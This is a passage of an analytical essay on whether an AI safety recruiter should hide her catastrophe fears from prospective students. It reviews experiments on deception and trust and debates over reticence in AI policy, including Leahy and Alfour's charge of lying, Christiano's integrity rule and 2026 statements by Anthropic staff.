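Suppose Ben joins Ana after the silent pitch and learns her motive from another student a year later. He might not care, he might stop believing what she tells him, or he might leave. In the experiments most useful to Ana, psychologists misled people in negotiations or games played for money, revealed the truth, and measured how much trust was left, but none of these experiments involved a recruiter who withheld a motive.

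### How people react to a misleading truth

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied "paltering", their word for misleading people with true statements. In their most realistic experiment, 80 students each played a landowner and negotiated face to face with a buyer secretly working for the researchers. The buyer planned a commercial development, which made the land much more valuable. When the student asked about the buyer's plans, some buyers admitted this and others falsely said they would build homes. The rest gave true but misleading answers, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

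The misleading answers worked nearly as well as the lie. Only 8% of the students who heard them believed the buyer had commercial plans, compared with 3% of those who heard the lie and 92% of those who heard the truth. On average, students would accept $46.5 million after a misleading answer, $45.2 million after the lie and $53.6 million after the truth. At that point they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally.

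Then the researchers revealed the buyer's plans. On a seven-point scale, trust fell by 1.85 points among students whose buyer had misled them and by 2.24 among those whose buyer had lied. Willingness to negotiate with the same person again fell by 2.1 points in both groups. Students rated the truthful buyers at 6.0 for honesty, the misleading ones at 3.0 and the liars at 2.3.

A recruiter who defends herself by saying that every word was true will probably gain little from it. But the experiment, with about 27 students in each group, was too small to show whether misleading damages trust less than lying. The difference in honesty ratings between misleading buyers and liars could plausibly be anything from zero to about 1.5 points. In an online version, 155 people who imagined the negotiation trusted the misleading buyer slightly more than the liar (2.54 against 2.18), though the gap could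 be due to chance, and they were equally reluctant to deal with either again. Webber may therefore be right that a misled listener keeps some trust in the speaker's plain statements, but it doesn't seem to be much.

People who mislead others also judge themselves leniently. In another experiment, 98 pairs negotiated over the same kind of land by online chat. Buyers whom the researchers had told to mislead rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7. The sellers rated it at 2.8 once they learned what the buyers had known. So Ana's feeling about how bad the minor-reason pitch would look is a poor guide. She would do better to describe the pitch to a doctoral student outside her group and ask how he would feel.

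In these negotiations, misleading people made a deal less likely even before anyone found out. Among buyers who reached a deal, those who misled made $1.6 million more profit than those told to be honest. But 15% of the buyers who misled failed to reach a deal, compared with 2% of the others. With the failures included, average profits were almost identical, at $10.6 million and $10.5 million. A recruiter who counts only the students who join could likewise overlook those who found her evasive and went elsewhere.

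Misleading someone seems worse if they have asked a direct question. Rogers and colleagues had 255 people imagine they had sold a car by describing how smoothly it drove and leaving out its engine trouble. Participants rated their own ethics at 2.74 if the buyer had asked about the engine and 3.41 if he hadn't. They were judging themselves, so an actual buyer might be harsher. If Ben asks Ana why she studies robustness and she talks about deployed systems, she should expect him to resent it more than if she had brought them up unprompted.

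One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper say she helped collect data only for its survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. None of the results above come from that survey.

The results apply best to the minor-reason pitch, in which Ana also replaces the real answer with a more acceptable one. They are weaker evidence about the silent pitch, because Rogers and colleagues didn't set out to measure reactions to silence. But their online scenario did include something similar, because the buyer who answered honestly about his plans had not mentioned a coming zoning change that would raise the land's value. When participants learned that he had known about it, they rated their trust in him at 3.54, which is below the middle of the scale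 but a full point above their trust in the misleading buyer. No buyer in the study volunteered the news, so we can't tell how much his silence reduced trust. It probably reduced trust less than misleading people would have.

The stakes were also different. The imaginary landowners had an obvious grievance because they stood to lose millions from what the buyer hid. Ben has less to resent than they did if he has enjoyed his year and would have joined anyway, but he may have more if he gave up a thesis topic he loved.

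### Whether trust comes back

Ana might hope that several years of good supervision would make up for a bad start. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested how well good behaviour repairs trust. In the study, 262 people, most aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. In each round, a player could keep $6 or pass it to the partner. Any money passed tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back.

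The researchers controlled the partner, who acted selfishly in the first two rounds by returning nothing, then returned $9 in every later round. Before the first two rounds, half the players also received messages falsely saying that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some players received an apology, some a promise to return $9 from then on, some both and some neither.

Among players who received neither a promise nor an apology, trust recovered well if the partner had only been selfish. If the partner had also lied, players were still 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money in round six, according to the researchers' fitted model. A promise raised passing in round three by 58 points if the partner had never lied, but by only about 7 points if he had. The apology made no significant difference in either case, but it was general and didn't mention the lie.

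This is bad news for anyone who gives the denying pitch. If Ben catches Ana in a lie about her motive, he has little reason to believe her promise to be open in future. She would have to offer him things he can check, such as her grant applications and an introduction to her former students.

Lying left even the partner worse off. Averaged over all versions of the game, a lying partner would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for one who was only selfish. In the next four rounds, he would have earned $3.95 a round instead of $6.48. At those rates, three rounds of reduced trust were enough to cancel what he had gained by lying.

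In a seven-round game lasting about an hour, Schweitzer and colleagues observed that trust recovered much more slowly after deception. They conclude that trust damaged by deception "never fully recovers", but the game was too short to show this, and their long-term figure comes from extending their model beyond the rounds played. A doctorate gives Ana far more time to regain Ben's trust, and he would see her in many situations besides the one in which she deceived him.

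On the other hand, the game made trust easier to recover than it might be in life. Players learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money, so they couldn't avoid seeing him behave well. Ben can leave the group and never see how Ana treats her students afterwards.

The experiment is least informative about the silent pitch. The partner lied by making explicit promises, which he broke within minutes. When players received no message, the partner treated them badly without deceiving them, and their trust mostly recovered. But they didn't later discover that he had been hiding something, as Ben would.

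### When people forgive a lie meant to help them

Ana could argue that she conceals her motive for Ben's own good, since she is trying to prevent a disaster that would kill him too. Some experimental evidence suggests he might forgive her. Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, found that lies told to benefit the listener can increase some kinds of trust.

In one of their experiments, 121 people each received a report from a partner about whether a coin had landed on heads or tails, and then had to choose one. A truthful report would probably earn the partner $2 and the listener nothing, while a false one would probably earn the partner $1.75 and the listener $1. A partner who lied was therefore giving up 25 cents so that the listener could have a dollar. After the researchers explained this, 56% of the people whose partner had lied trusted that partner with money in a second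 game, compared with 32% of those whose partner had told the truth.

Whether the liar made a sacrifice didn't matter much. In a further experiment with 293 people, 59% trusted a partner whose lie had benefited both sides, and 36% trusted one who had passed up the chance to tell such a lie. This helps Ana's case a little, because she benefits from recruiting Ben and also believes it is good for him.

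But the truthful partners in these experiments were also unkind, because telling the truth left the other person with nothing. Levine and Schweitzer separated honesty from kindness in an experiment with 974 people by adding cases in which the truth helped the listener and the lie hurt them.

| What the partner did | Share of people who then trusted him with money |
|---|---|
| Told a lie that helped the listener | 71% |
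| Told a truth that helped the listener | 66% |
| Told a truth that hurt the listener | 28% |
| Told a lie that hurt the listener | 22% |

Nearly all of the difference came from whether the partner had helped. Ana could therefore get the same benefit by being considerate and honest, for example by giving Ben the full pitch and promising him a reference even if he turns her down. Since she can make an honest pitch kindly, a lie wouldn't help her.

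Levine and Schweitzer's last experiment shows why this sort of trust isn't enough for a student. They told 457 people about a partner who had either told four helpful lies or told the truth four times at the other person's expense. In a game about sharing money, 57% trusted the liar and 40% trusted the truth-teller. In another game, the partner reported whether a jar held an odd or even amount of money. Players could rely on the report and win $1.50 if it was true, or check it and get $1. The liar's report was relied on by 37% of players, and the truth-teller's by 57%.

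People apparently thought that the liar meant well but that they couldn't take his word for things. Ben needs to believe that Ana wishes him well, but he also constantly has to take her word, for instance that an experiment is worth three months or that his results are good enough to publish. If he had to check all of that himself, he would lose much of the benefit of having a supervisor.

The lies in these games also gave people extra money, which almost everybody wants, whereas Ana would be guessing about what is good for Ben. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies, with 2,260 people, of lies that depend on this kind of guess. Listeners doubted that the liar had good intentions, felt that he had violated their autonomy and thought that he had misjudged what they wanted. They disliked these lies even when they got the outcome they preferred. A liar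 who explained his good intentions undid only some of the harm.

In Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, Levine says that, as a general rule, if there is any question about whether the lie is better than the truth, "people would prefer not to be deceived". There is certainly a question in Ben's case, since he may think that a 20% chance of catastrophe is absurd, or he may agree with it and want to work on something more urgent than robustness. These studies concerned lies, so Ben might be less offended by silence, but participants disliked explanations like "I didn't tell you because it was better for you not to know".

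*Artful Paltering*, *Promises and lies* and *Prosocial lies* all found that deception damages people's trust in a speaker's word. The three papers used different games and their other findings differed somewhat, but Maurice Schweitzer co-wrote all of them, so their shared result is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate groups.

### Openness about vaccines

A recruiter may accept that deception is risky and still worry that openness will drive people away. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) compared open and vague messages about vaccines in experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Messages that were open about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague, reassuring messages lowered trust and made people more inclined to believe conspiracy theories, without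 persuading more people to get vaccinated.

So acceptance and trust can move in opposite directions. If the same is true of recruiting, Ana's full pitch might win fewer students but make those who heard it more willing to believe her, including some who said no. The result for vague messages is more surprising, because it suggests that a vague pitch might damage trust without recruiting anyone extra. But these people were reading about a vaccine's properties, not the motives of the person recommending it, and they hadn't discovered that anyone had hidden something from them. *Lying increases trust in science* also predicts that trust falls when scientists are open about bad news, so openness may not always raise trust.

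*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* comes closer to what Ben might feel after the silent pitch. It reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% of them said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical about vaccines in general, much as a disappointed student might become suspicious of other AI safety researchers. Of those 265 people, about 61% felt that key information had been missing. However, people aren't always right about what changed their minds, and the survey left out everyone who heard the same messages and had no objection.

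People may also punish some kinds of openness. Le and Chopik's recent review, *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society*, cites a 2023 finding that people punish those who admit lying is occasionally acceptable more than those who say honesty is always the best policy, even if the latter don't live up to it. This complicates the case for meta-honesty. Ana would probably do better to tell Ben her motive than to explain her policy on disclosing motives.

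### A break-even calculation for the silent pitch

None of these experiments measured how many people quit a job or a doctorate after learning that someone had misled them. Ana can still work out, using only invented numbers, how likely discovery would have to be before the silent pitch recruited fewer people than the full one.

Suppose she could approach 100 researchers. She would recruit 10 of them with the full pitch and 16 with the silent pitch. If she used the silent pitch and her motive became known, 8 of the 16 would leave, and she would lose 4 later recruits who had heard about it. That loss of 12 would leave her with 4.

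If p is the chance that the motive comes out, the silent pitch yields 16 − 12p recruits on average, ranging from 16 if discovery is impossible to 4 if it is certain. The two pitches are equal when 16 − 12p = 10, so the silent pitch does worse if p is above one half.

The number of later recruits she would lose is probably the hardest to estimate, because she would never meet most of them. Only that number varies in the table.

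| Later recruits lost if the motive comes out | Average yield of the silent pitch | The silent pitch does worse than the full pitch if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 − 8p | 75% |
| 4 | 16 − 12p | 50% |
| 12 | 16 − 20p | 30% |

Ana can take a fairly large risk of discovery and still gain overall if nobody outside the group cares, but a 30% risk is already too high if the story puts off a dozen people.

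Ana will probably also underestimate p. Suppose each of her 16 recruits has a 5% chance of finding out, independently of the others, and that anyone who finds out tells the rest. The chance that at least one finds out is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%, which is above the break-even point in the original example. In practice the risk for each student may be much higher than 5%, since a doctorate lasts for years and students could learn her motives from her colleagues, funders or old essays.

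She may also overestimate how much she gains from the silent pitch. Le and Chopik describe several studies in which people expected honest bad news to hurt the listener more than it did. A recruiter who dreads saying "catastrophe" could easily make a similar mistake. If the silent pitch really won 13 people instead of 16, and losses after discovery stayed at 12, it would do worse than the full pitch once p passed one quarter.

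The calculation also assumes that she must either tell people her motive at the start or never tell them. She could instead open with the technical problem and explain her motive before anyone commits. Suppose that of the 8 students who leave in the original example, 4 leave because they dislike her motive and 4 because she hid it. If she told all 16 before they joined, 4 would decline and 12 would stay, and she would have no hidden motive for them to discover later. That is more students than the full pitch would recruit, and the silent pitch would do better only if the chance of discovery were below one third.

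The count of recruits gives a student who stays but no longer believes Ana the same weight as one who trusts her completely. It also gives full weight to a student who spends three years on a kind of robustness that Ana thinks is irrelevant. And the calculation considers only Ana's interests. If p were 10%, the silent pitch would yield 14.8 recruits on average and look like a clear success, but Ben would still have chosen his doctorate without a fact he had a claim to know.

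## Whether concealment damages later coordination

Ana's break-even calculation counts only her own recruits. If many researchers leave out their fears as she does, people who never met any of them may also be harmed. Preventing a catastrophe might require AI companies to halt a project together, governments to enforce the halt, and researchers to refuse well-paid work. Most of these people can't judge how dangerous a new system is, so they depend on the people closest to it to tell them. If those people have spent years expressing less fear than they feel, others may not know how seriously to take a warning from them.

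Outsiders do depend on insiders' word. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls the insiders' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but says members of Congress need to hear them anyway. The need for joint action is more debatable. Someone who expects one careful company to solve the technical problem has less reason to care whether outsiders believe its staff.

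Concealment could damage coordination by leading listeners to discount later warnings or mistake silence for a lack of concern, or by keeping people who share a worry from knowing that others do.

### Discounted warnings

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is highly dangerous. He hears from a researcher who gives a warning 90% of the time when the danger is high and 10% of the time when it is low. Out of 1,000 such systems, about 100 would be highly dangerous, and she would give warnings for about 90 of those and about 90 of the 900 safer ones. Half of her warnings would be right, so hearing one should raise the official's estimate from 10% to 50%.

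Now suppose that half of the people who speak about AI ignore the evidence and warn at random half the time, perhaps because they want attention or investors. The official can't tell the two kinds of speaker apart. On average, a speaker from this mixed group would warn about 70 of the 100 dangerous systems and 270 of the 900 safer ones. Only 70 of those 340 warnings would be right, so a single warning should raise his estimate that a system is dangerous to about 21%. He would need three independent warnings to get past 50%, and researchers who have agreed among themselves what to say don't give independent warnings.

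This describes people who exaggerate or speak for effect, but Ana understates. If she judges danger as well as the reliable researcher but keeps half of her warnings to herself, she warns about 45 dangerous systems and 45 safer ones, and half of her warnings are still right.

| Who is speaking | Official's estimate after a warning | Official's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable researcher | 50% | 1.2% |
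| Someone from the mixed group | 21% | 4.5% |
| An equally good judge who keeps half her warnings to herself | 50% | 6.0% |

Because Ana usually holds back, a warning from her could be stronger evidence of danger than one from somebody who speaks freely. If she mostly suppressed her weaker worries, which are more often false alarms, she might warn about 45 dangerous systems and only 18 safer ones, so 71% of her warnings would be right.

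So reticence alone doesn't discredit a later warning, but the reason for it can. If the official learns that Ana used to choose her words for their effect, he will wonder what effect she wants now, and he may put her in the mixed group. *Fibbers' forecasts are worthless* recommends ignoring what people with a record of lying tell you, and Schweitzer and colleagues' players did much the same with promises from a partner who had lied. The denying pitch would expose Ana to this treatment, and the minor-reason pitch probably would too, but having said nothing would be less likely to.

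A speaker can reduce the suspicion by giving something up. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. He pointed out in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Someone warning people for publicity would be less likely to give up those shares. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his employer before Anthropic, so he hasn't removed every financial motive.

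Sincere people can also damage the credibility of warnings. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. As far as we know, that engineer concealed nothing. An overconfident forecaster may do more to make people discount warnings than a quiet one.

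### Silence that listeners take for lack of concern

Reticence does more harm before any warning comes. The official should lower his estimate from 10% to about 1% when a reliable researcher says nothing, but only to 6% when a reticent one does. If he doesn't know the researcher is reticent, he may settle on 1% when the evidence supports 6%, and feel reassured because he consulted an expert.

People can give false reassurance about AI risk by mentioning it too mildly. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Olivia describes the usual message from people in AI policy as "immense potential, but also immense risks", followed by a call to balance innovation and safety. She wouldn't call this lying, but it doesn't sound like it comes from someone who thinks we might all die, and she suspects officials therefore take the risk less seriously than they should.

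Soares thinks that asking for too little sends the same signal. *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger* discusses SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to include regulations "with teeth". The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. Soares noticed national politicians attacking AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a gift to established companies, as though AI were an ordinary industry. He thinks this reaction was natural, because people who expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than annual reports.

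One of SB 1047's drafters drew the opposite lesson, that the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that both of them interpreted the events to fit what they already believed. We can't rerun the vote with a blunter bill, so SB 1047 is poor evidence for either side.

### Worried people who think they are alone

Even people who judge the danger correctly may do nothing if each believes that nobody else is worried. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people had privately opposed their governments for years without knowing how many others did.

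A small example shows how fragile the result can be. Ten researchers in Ben's department all want the department to refuse a contract with a reckless AI company. One will speak up whatever happens. Another will speak once one person has spoken, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the person who needed one companion had needed two, only the first would have spoken, and the other nine would have seemed content with the contract.

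Ana could easily cause such a failure without meaning to. If Ben already worries about AI and hears her talk for an hour about unfamiliar inputs, he may decide that robustness researchers don't share his worry and be slower to mention it to the next person.

*Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI discussions* describes a project to get leading figures to debate AGI in public, and calls coordination "impossible" without common knowledge of what the people involved believe. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. "Impossible" is too strong, because people can support the same law for different reasons, as Sunstein observed, and a company that agrees to halt a project mainly needs to know that its rivals will halt too. But a company that has never heard its rivals express fear has little reason to think they would agree to stop.

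### Leahy and Alfour's charge of lying

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour ran Conjecture, the AI safety company behind those discussions. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they accused much of their own field of wrecking coordination in this way. Many of the researchers, investors and politicians they had talked to about pausing AI development described the same approach. These people said that stopping progress towards AGI would be great but was infeasible, so they would argue for something feasible. They added that nobody would listen to their feasible proposals if they sounded too extreme, so they would be tactical in what they said while avoiding outright lies.

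Leahy and Alfour replied that this was still lying. They define lying as "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", regardless of the person's intentions or whether it feels like lying. They called it "lying for personal gain" when someone says things mainly to mislead people about her beliefs in order to gain influence.

Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits itself to conditions for developing more powerful models. They claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed that all progress towards AGI would already have stopped in a saner world, and that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying if it didn't stop. Yet, by their account, these people endorsed scaling policies much more loudly than they stated those beliefs. When Leahy and Alfour asked politicians for a halt, they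 heard that even most safety researchers disagreed with them. They wrote that the "loudest silence" came from Paul Christiano.

Most of this criticism is about preference falsification. People who favored a halt kept quiet because the idea lay outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public treats as respectable, and their silence helped keep it there. Leahy and Alfour told them, "YOU ARE the Overton window." Each person's silence also made it harder for others to speak, and junior people copied the leaders and funders.

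Leahy and Alfour imagined that this could end with Christiano's organisation and Open Philanthropy announcing that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop. Safety staff at the AI companies would echo them, followed by the company leaders who agreed. Everyone could then organise against the companies that kept racing and settle on a public plan. Leahy and Alfour accepted that honest people would lose influence in the short term. They thought people should be honest even if it seemed to them to increase the risk of catastrophe, partly because tactical speech has more unintended consequences than people expect.

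### Whether the accused were hiding anything

Christiano answered that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

Christiano's estimate of the risk was public. Eric Neyman, who disclosed that he worked for Christiano, reported that ControlAI had sent a truck around London's Parliament Square playing a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. Leahy and Alfour could fairly reply that they had accused Christiano of silence about stopping AI, not about its dangers. But ControlAI, which was connected with their company, Conjecture, had also been less than open about who was speaking. Its website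 did not name its director, Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, until after 18 October, days before Leahy and Alfour's post.

Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, thought Leahy and Alfour had misdescribed what people privately believed. Many doubted that merely pausing the training of larger models would help, because chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. Some would have preferred to halt chip production, which is much harder to arrange. Greenblatt thought well-designed scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them. People who agree with him and endorse scaling policies are saying what they believe.

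This reply seems right about some of the accused, but nobody counted how many. Leahy and Alfour were reporting private conversations that others can't check. Simeon, a commenter who had spoken to many people in AI policy, said the pattern was very common. He recalled that one of the most senior of these people had called a 2023 open letter on AI stupid because it would make later policy work harder.

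Neyman also objected to accusing people of bad faith without very strong evidence. He argued that once you treat someone's words as a calculated move, you can't take them at face value and discussion becomes almost impossible. The accusation can also lead people to discount what safety researchers say, which should worry Leahy and Alfour. An official who believed them would conclude that safety researchers say whatever gains them influence, and would have less reason to listen when those researchers called for a halt.

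### The objection to their definition

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post said that people don't call hiding a belief a "lie", and that Leahy and Alfour had used a loaded term to put their opponents on the defensive. He would have accepted "mislead". He also said it wasn't dishonest to argue for one's second choice. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as she doesn't misrepresent her preference.

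Daniel Filan pointed out that he takes an iron supplement once a week and rarely mentions it. People who talk to him predictably believe he doesn't take one, yet he isn't lying to them. He thought the definition needed to allow for what listeners expect to hear, as Grice's account does.

Alfour returned to the subject in *On lies and liars*. He was disappointed that one critic had appealed to the courtroom oath, arguing that witnesses wouldn't have to promise "the whole truth" as well as the truth if omissions were already lies. This is a fairly good point about the word "lie", but courts ask for the whole truth because a witness can do serious harm by leaving things out, which was the point Leahy and Alfour cared about.

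Their definition also fits recruiting badly. If Ben predictably left a five-minute poster session thinking that Ana cared about hospitals, the definition would make her silent pitch a lie even if she hadn't meant him to think so. The complaint about coordination doesn't depend on the definition, though, because Ben will be just as wrong about what robustness researchers fear whether we call Ana's silence lying, misleading or withholding.

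### Bioweapons and poisoned wells

Eli Tyre agreed with almost everything in the post except its framing. He had recently talked to people in AI policy while evaluating a grant. He thought many of them argued for regulation by saying that AI could help someone build a biological weapon. They believed this, but they worried more about AI taking over, and they talked about bioweapons because officials found them easier to take seriously.

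Tyre didn't call this lying, since the danger was real and people in politics normally leave out many of their beliefs. He would call it lying if someone asked the advisers directly about a takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they thought. Still, he was alarmed that officials who might have been able to act were taking advice from people who thought superintelligence could transform the world by 2028 but kept quiet about it to protect their credibility.

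Here the policy may suffer as well as the official's understanding. An official who worries only about bioweapons could reasonably decide to remove dangerous biology from a model's training data and consider the job done, like Ben gathering better data from hospitals.

The advisers were cautious because of a risk Tyre called "poisoning the well". Enthusiastic newcomers get meetings with congressional staff, make basic political mistakes and propose a licensing system for AI. The staff are polite but laugh about it afterwards. Six months later, an established group proposes nearly the same thing and finds that people already associate the idea with fools. Tyre thought this did happen, and he had heard second-hand of someone in Washington who lost standing by admitting to a fear of superintelligence. Olivia had heard a similar story about a congressional office.

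But he also thought the fear of poisoning the well led established people to pressure others to say the same acceptable things, so nobody widened the range of acceptable opinion. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and was Olivia's partner in the dialogue, went further. He said that for about five years, people in AI policy had been the loudest in telling others not to discuss existential risk in public, and that policy began to change when people started ignoring that advice in 2023. He acknowledged another possible explanation, that officials would have laughed at such warnings before ChatGPT and GPT-4.

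That explanation matters for judging the advisers. If nobody would have listened before 2023, their reticence did little harm until then, and a habit that was sensible in 2018 may have become harmful without anyone noticing.

### A Senate hearing

Habryka cited a Senate hearing as a counterexample to a common defense of reticence, that people would answer honestly if asked. Senator Gary Peters asked about the risk from artificial general intelligence and how soon it might matter. Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation and an influential figure in AI policy, began his answer with "I don't know", said it was a difficult question, and moved on to audits, standards and the supply of computing power. Habryka thought this was a poor summary of what Matheny believed.

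Others disagreed about how much it proved. Arthur Conmy watched the recording and noted that Peters had ended by asking how fast things were moving, so Matheny might have been expressing uncertainty about the timing. Ben Pace replied that the senator had used the word "apocalyptic" and that the other two witnesses had responded to it. He thought Matheny had avoided the question, which he considered hiding rather than lying. Conmy mostly agreed that Matheny had chosen not to discuss the risk. Tyre was undecided about whether to call the answer a lie. Evan Hubinger thought calling it a lie was "a bit of a stretch", though the answer somewhat disappointed him.

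None of them knew for certain what Matheny believed, and he may really have been unsure. One vague answer can't show how people generally behave, but it does show that someone can ask an expert a fairly direct question in a formal setting and still not find out whether the expert is worried. Ben would be even less likely to find out by asking a casual question at a poster.

Hubinger thought people should say openly that AI could cause a catastrophe, but not that everyone should have to endorse a pause. He thought climate scientists had similarly helped by confirming the danger of climate change, but that pressing them to call for an end to economic growth had done harm. He added that he would press a magic button to stop all progress towards AGI for 50 years if he had one. A recruiter can use the same distinction. Ana should tell Ben why she does the work, but she needn't take a position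 on every proposed law.

### Christiano's rule for acting with integrity

In *Integrity for consequentialists*, Christiano (2016) proposed a way to decide when concealment does too much harm, years before Leahy and Alfour singled him out. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and Hoffman observes in *Taking integrity literally* that simple reasoning of this kind often seems to imply that you should trick people for the greater good. Christiano modifies this reasoning by pretending, when he considers an action, that choosing it would cause everyone to know he is the kind of person who chooses it.

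For example, if he is tempted to share a friend's secret, he imagines that she had known he would. She might then never have told him, and her trust is usually worth more to him than anything he could gain by sharing the secret. Ana's minor-reason pitch fails here, as it failed Bok's test, because it works only on students who don't know the policy behind it.

People judge Christiano by their experience of him and of similar people, by his reputation, and by what they can guess about his character. He thinks these together give him about as much reason to behave well as he would have if people learned about his choices by magic.

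Christiano also argues that people can't avoid the expected loss by making discovery unlikely. If Alice catches only 5% of some kind of bad behaviour instead of 50%, she needs a punishment about ten times as large to deter it. She also sees fewer cases, so each one she catches affects her opinion more. In Ana's original calculation, she has a 50% chance of being discovered and losing 12 recruits, so she loses 6 on average. At a 5% chance, a reaction ten times as strong would lose 120 recruits, which is still 6 on average. Ana will never have 120 recruits, but other people in AI safety might lose them. Christiano presents this as a strong tendency, not an exact law.

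His rule does allow some lies. He says he will probably lie if someone asks a question he doesn't want to answer and declining would give the answer away. This doesn't help Ana much, because she would have to be happy for every student to know that she lies about her motives when they ask.

*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* reasonably objects that we trust a person who abhors lying more than one who avoids it to protect her reputation, so someone who values integrity only as a means may look suspicious. Ben would probably feel safer with a supervisor who told him the truth because he deserved it than with one who had calculated that honesty was useful. Six years later, Christiano still broadly endorsed *Integrity for consequentialists*, but he had become more sympathetic to other moral norms and thought his earlier attempts to force them all into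 a consequentialist justification had involved some motivated reasoning.

### Losing trust in a whole group

People judge Christiano partly by others like him, so he also considers how his conduct affects those others. Habryka's greatest fears in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* concern this kind of shared reputation. He sympathised with people who didn't explain existential risk to every stranger, but he objected to people in Washington who recruited fellow effective altruists into important policy jobs, asked them to play down how well they knew each other, and punished those who talked.

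He feared an "irrecoverable loss of trust" if the public noticed that a tightly connected group with an unusual ideology had gained power while hiding its connections. Outsiders who couldn't tell who belonged to the group might become suspicious of everyone. He also thought secrecy hides evidence of its own costs, because the people involved have every reason to cover up problems.

Habryka based part of his argument on FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor to effective altruism. After FTX collapsed in one of the largest frauds in recent American history, he thought the public had good reason to want to know who was connected with whom. He made exceptions for people hiding from persecution, but he didn't think embarrassment about effective altruism was a comparable reason for concealment.

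Habryka's fear had some basis, but its first test had fairly mild results. In 2023, *Politico* published articles describing a network of effective altruists with influence over AI policy in Washington. Olivia thought the exposure had so far done very little to block their work, and hoped others would conclude that they could safely be more open. The public may react less strongly than Habryka expected, or most people may not have read the articles.

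Habryka also complained that Alfour, a fellow critic of reticence, had once tried hard to get LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that such criticism made diplomatic relationships harder. Olivia, who had worked at Conjecture for about half a year, had heard a somewhat different account. If Habryka's version is right, it suggests that people are strongly tempted to stay tactically silent once they have relationships to protect, though it doesn't refute Leahy and Alfour's argument.

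### Soares's evidence that bluntness works

Soares had better evidence for candour than the fate of SB 1047. He and Yudkowsky asked well-known people to endorse their blunt book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. The friend who had helped draft SB 1047 admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" his picture of what people in Washington would accept.

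Soares is open about the limits of this evidence. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. He was also asking readers to order the book in advance, so he had a reason to stress the good news. His friend pointed out that even if courage worked in 2025, it might have failed in 2023. A retired official also risks much less by endorsing a book than a senator does by casting a vote. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public, which looks like preference falsification among the people whose support mattered most.

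He also recalls a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought the process could begin within three years. The guests had softened their message for a listener who was more worried than they sounded. This is only one official, but Ana could make the same mistake about Ben.

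Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem, not being rude or certain. In the discussion under *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, he approves of saying "The race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky". He disapproves when someone who fears superintelligence says only that we can all agree terrorists shouldn't get bioweapons. He is happy for people to tell a senator that the two sides needn't agree and can work together where their interests overlap. Ana tells Ben something close to this in the full pitch.

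One commenter, who disagreed with Soares about much else, thought people should find the claim they can state without embarrassment, even if it is only that the risk is real and society should do more about it. Another warned against treating a claim as obvious when listeners find it strange, because they may feel taken for idiots. Ana can follow both pieces of advice by stating her 20% plainly and admitting that Ben may find it odd.

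### The statements of autumn 2026

In his resignation post of 8 September 2026, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear in private. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and said of Anthropic that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, said that the more senior employees were generally more concerned.

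*AI #185*, a weekly review of AI news, calls what happened a "preference cascade". People had already begun to admit that they thought AI might kill everyone, and Coxon turned the cascade into "an avalanche". His remark about executives and the speed with which others joined him both fit Kuran's theory well.

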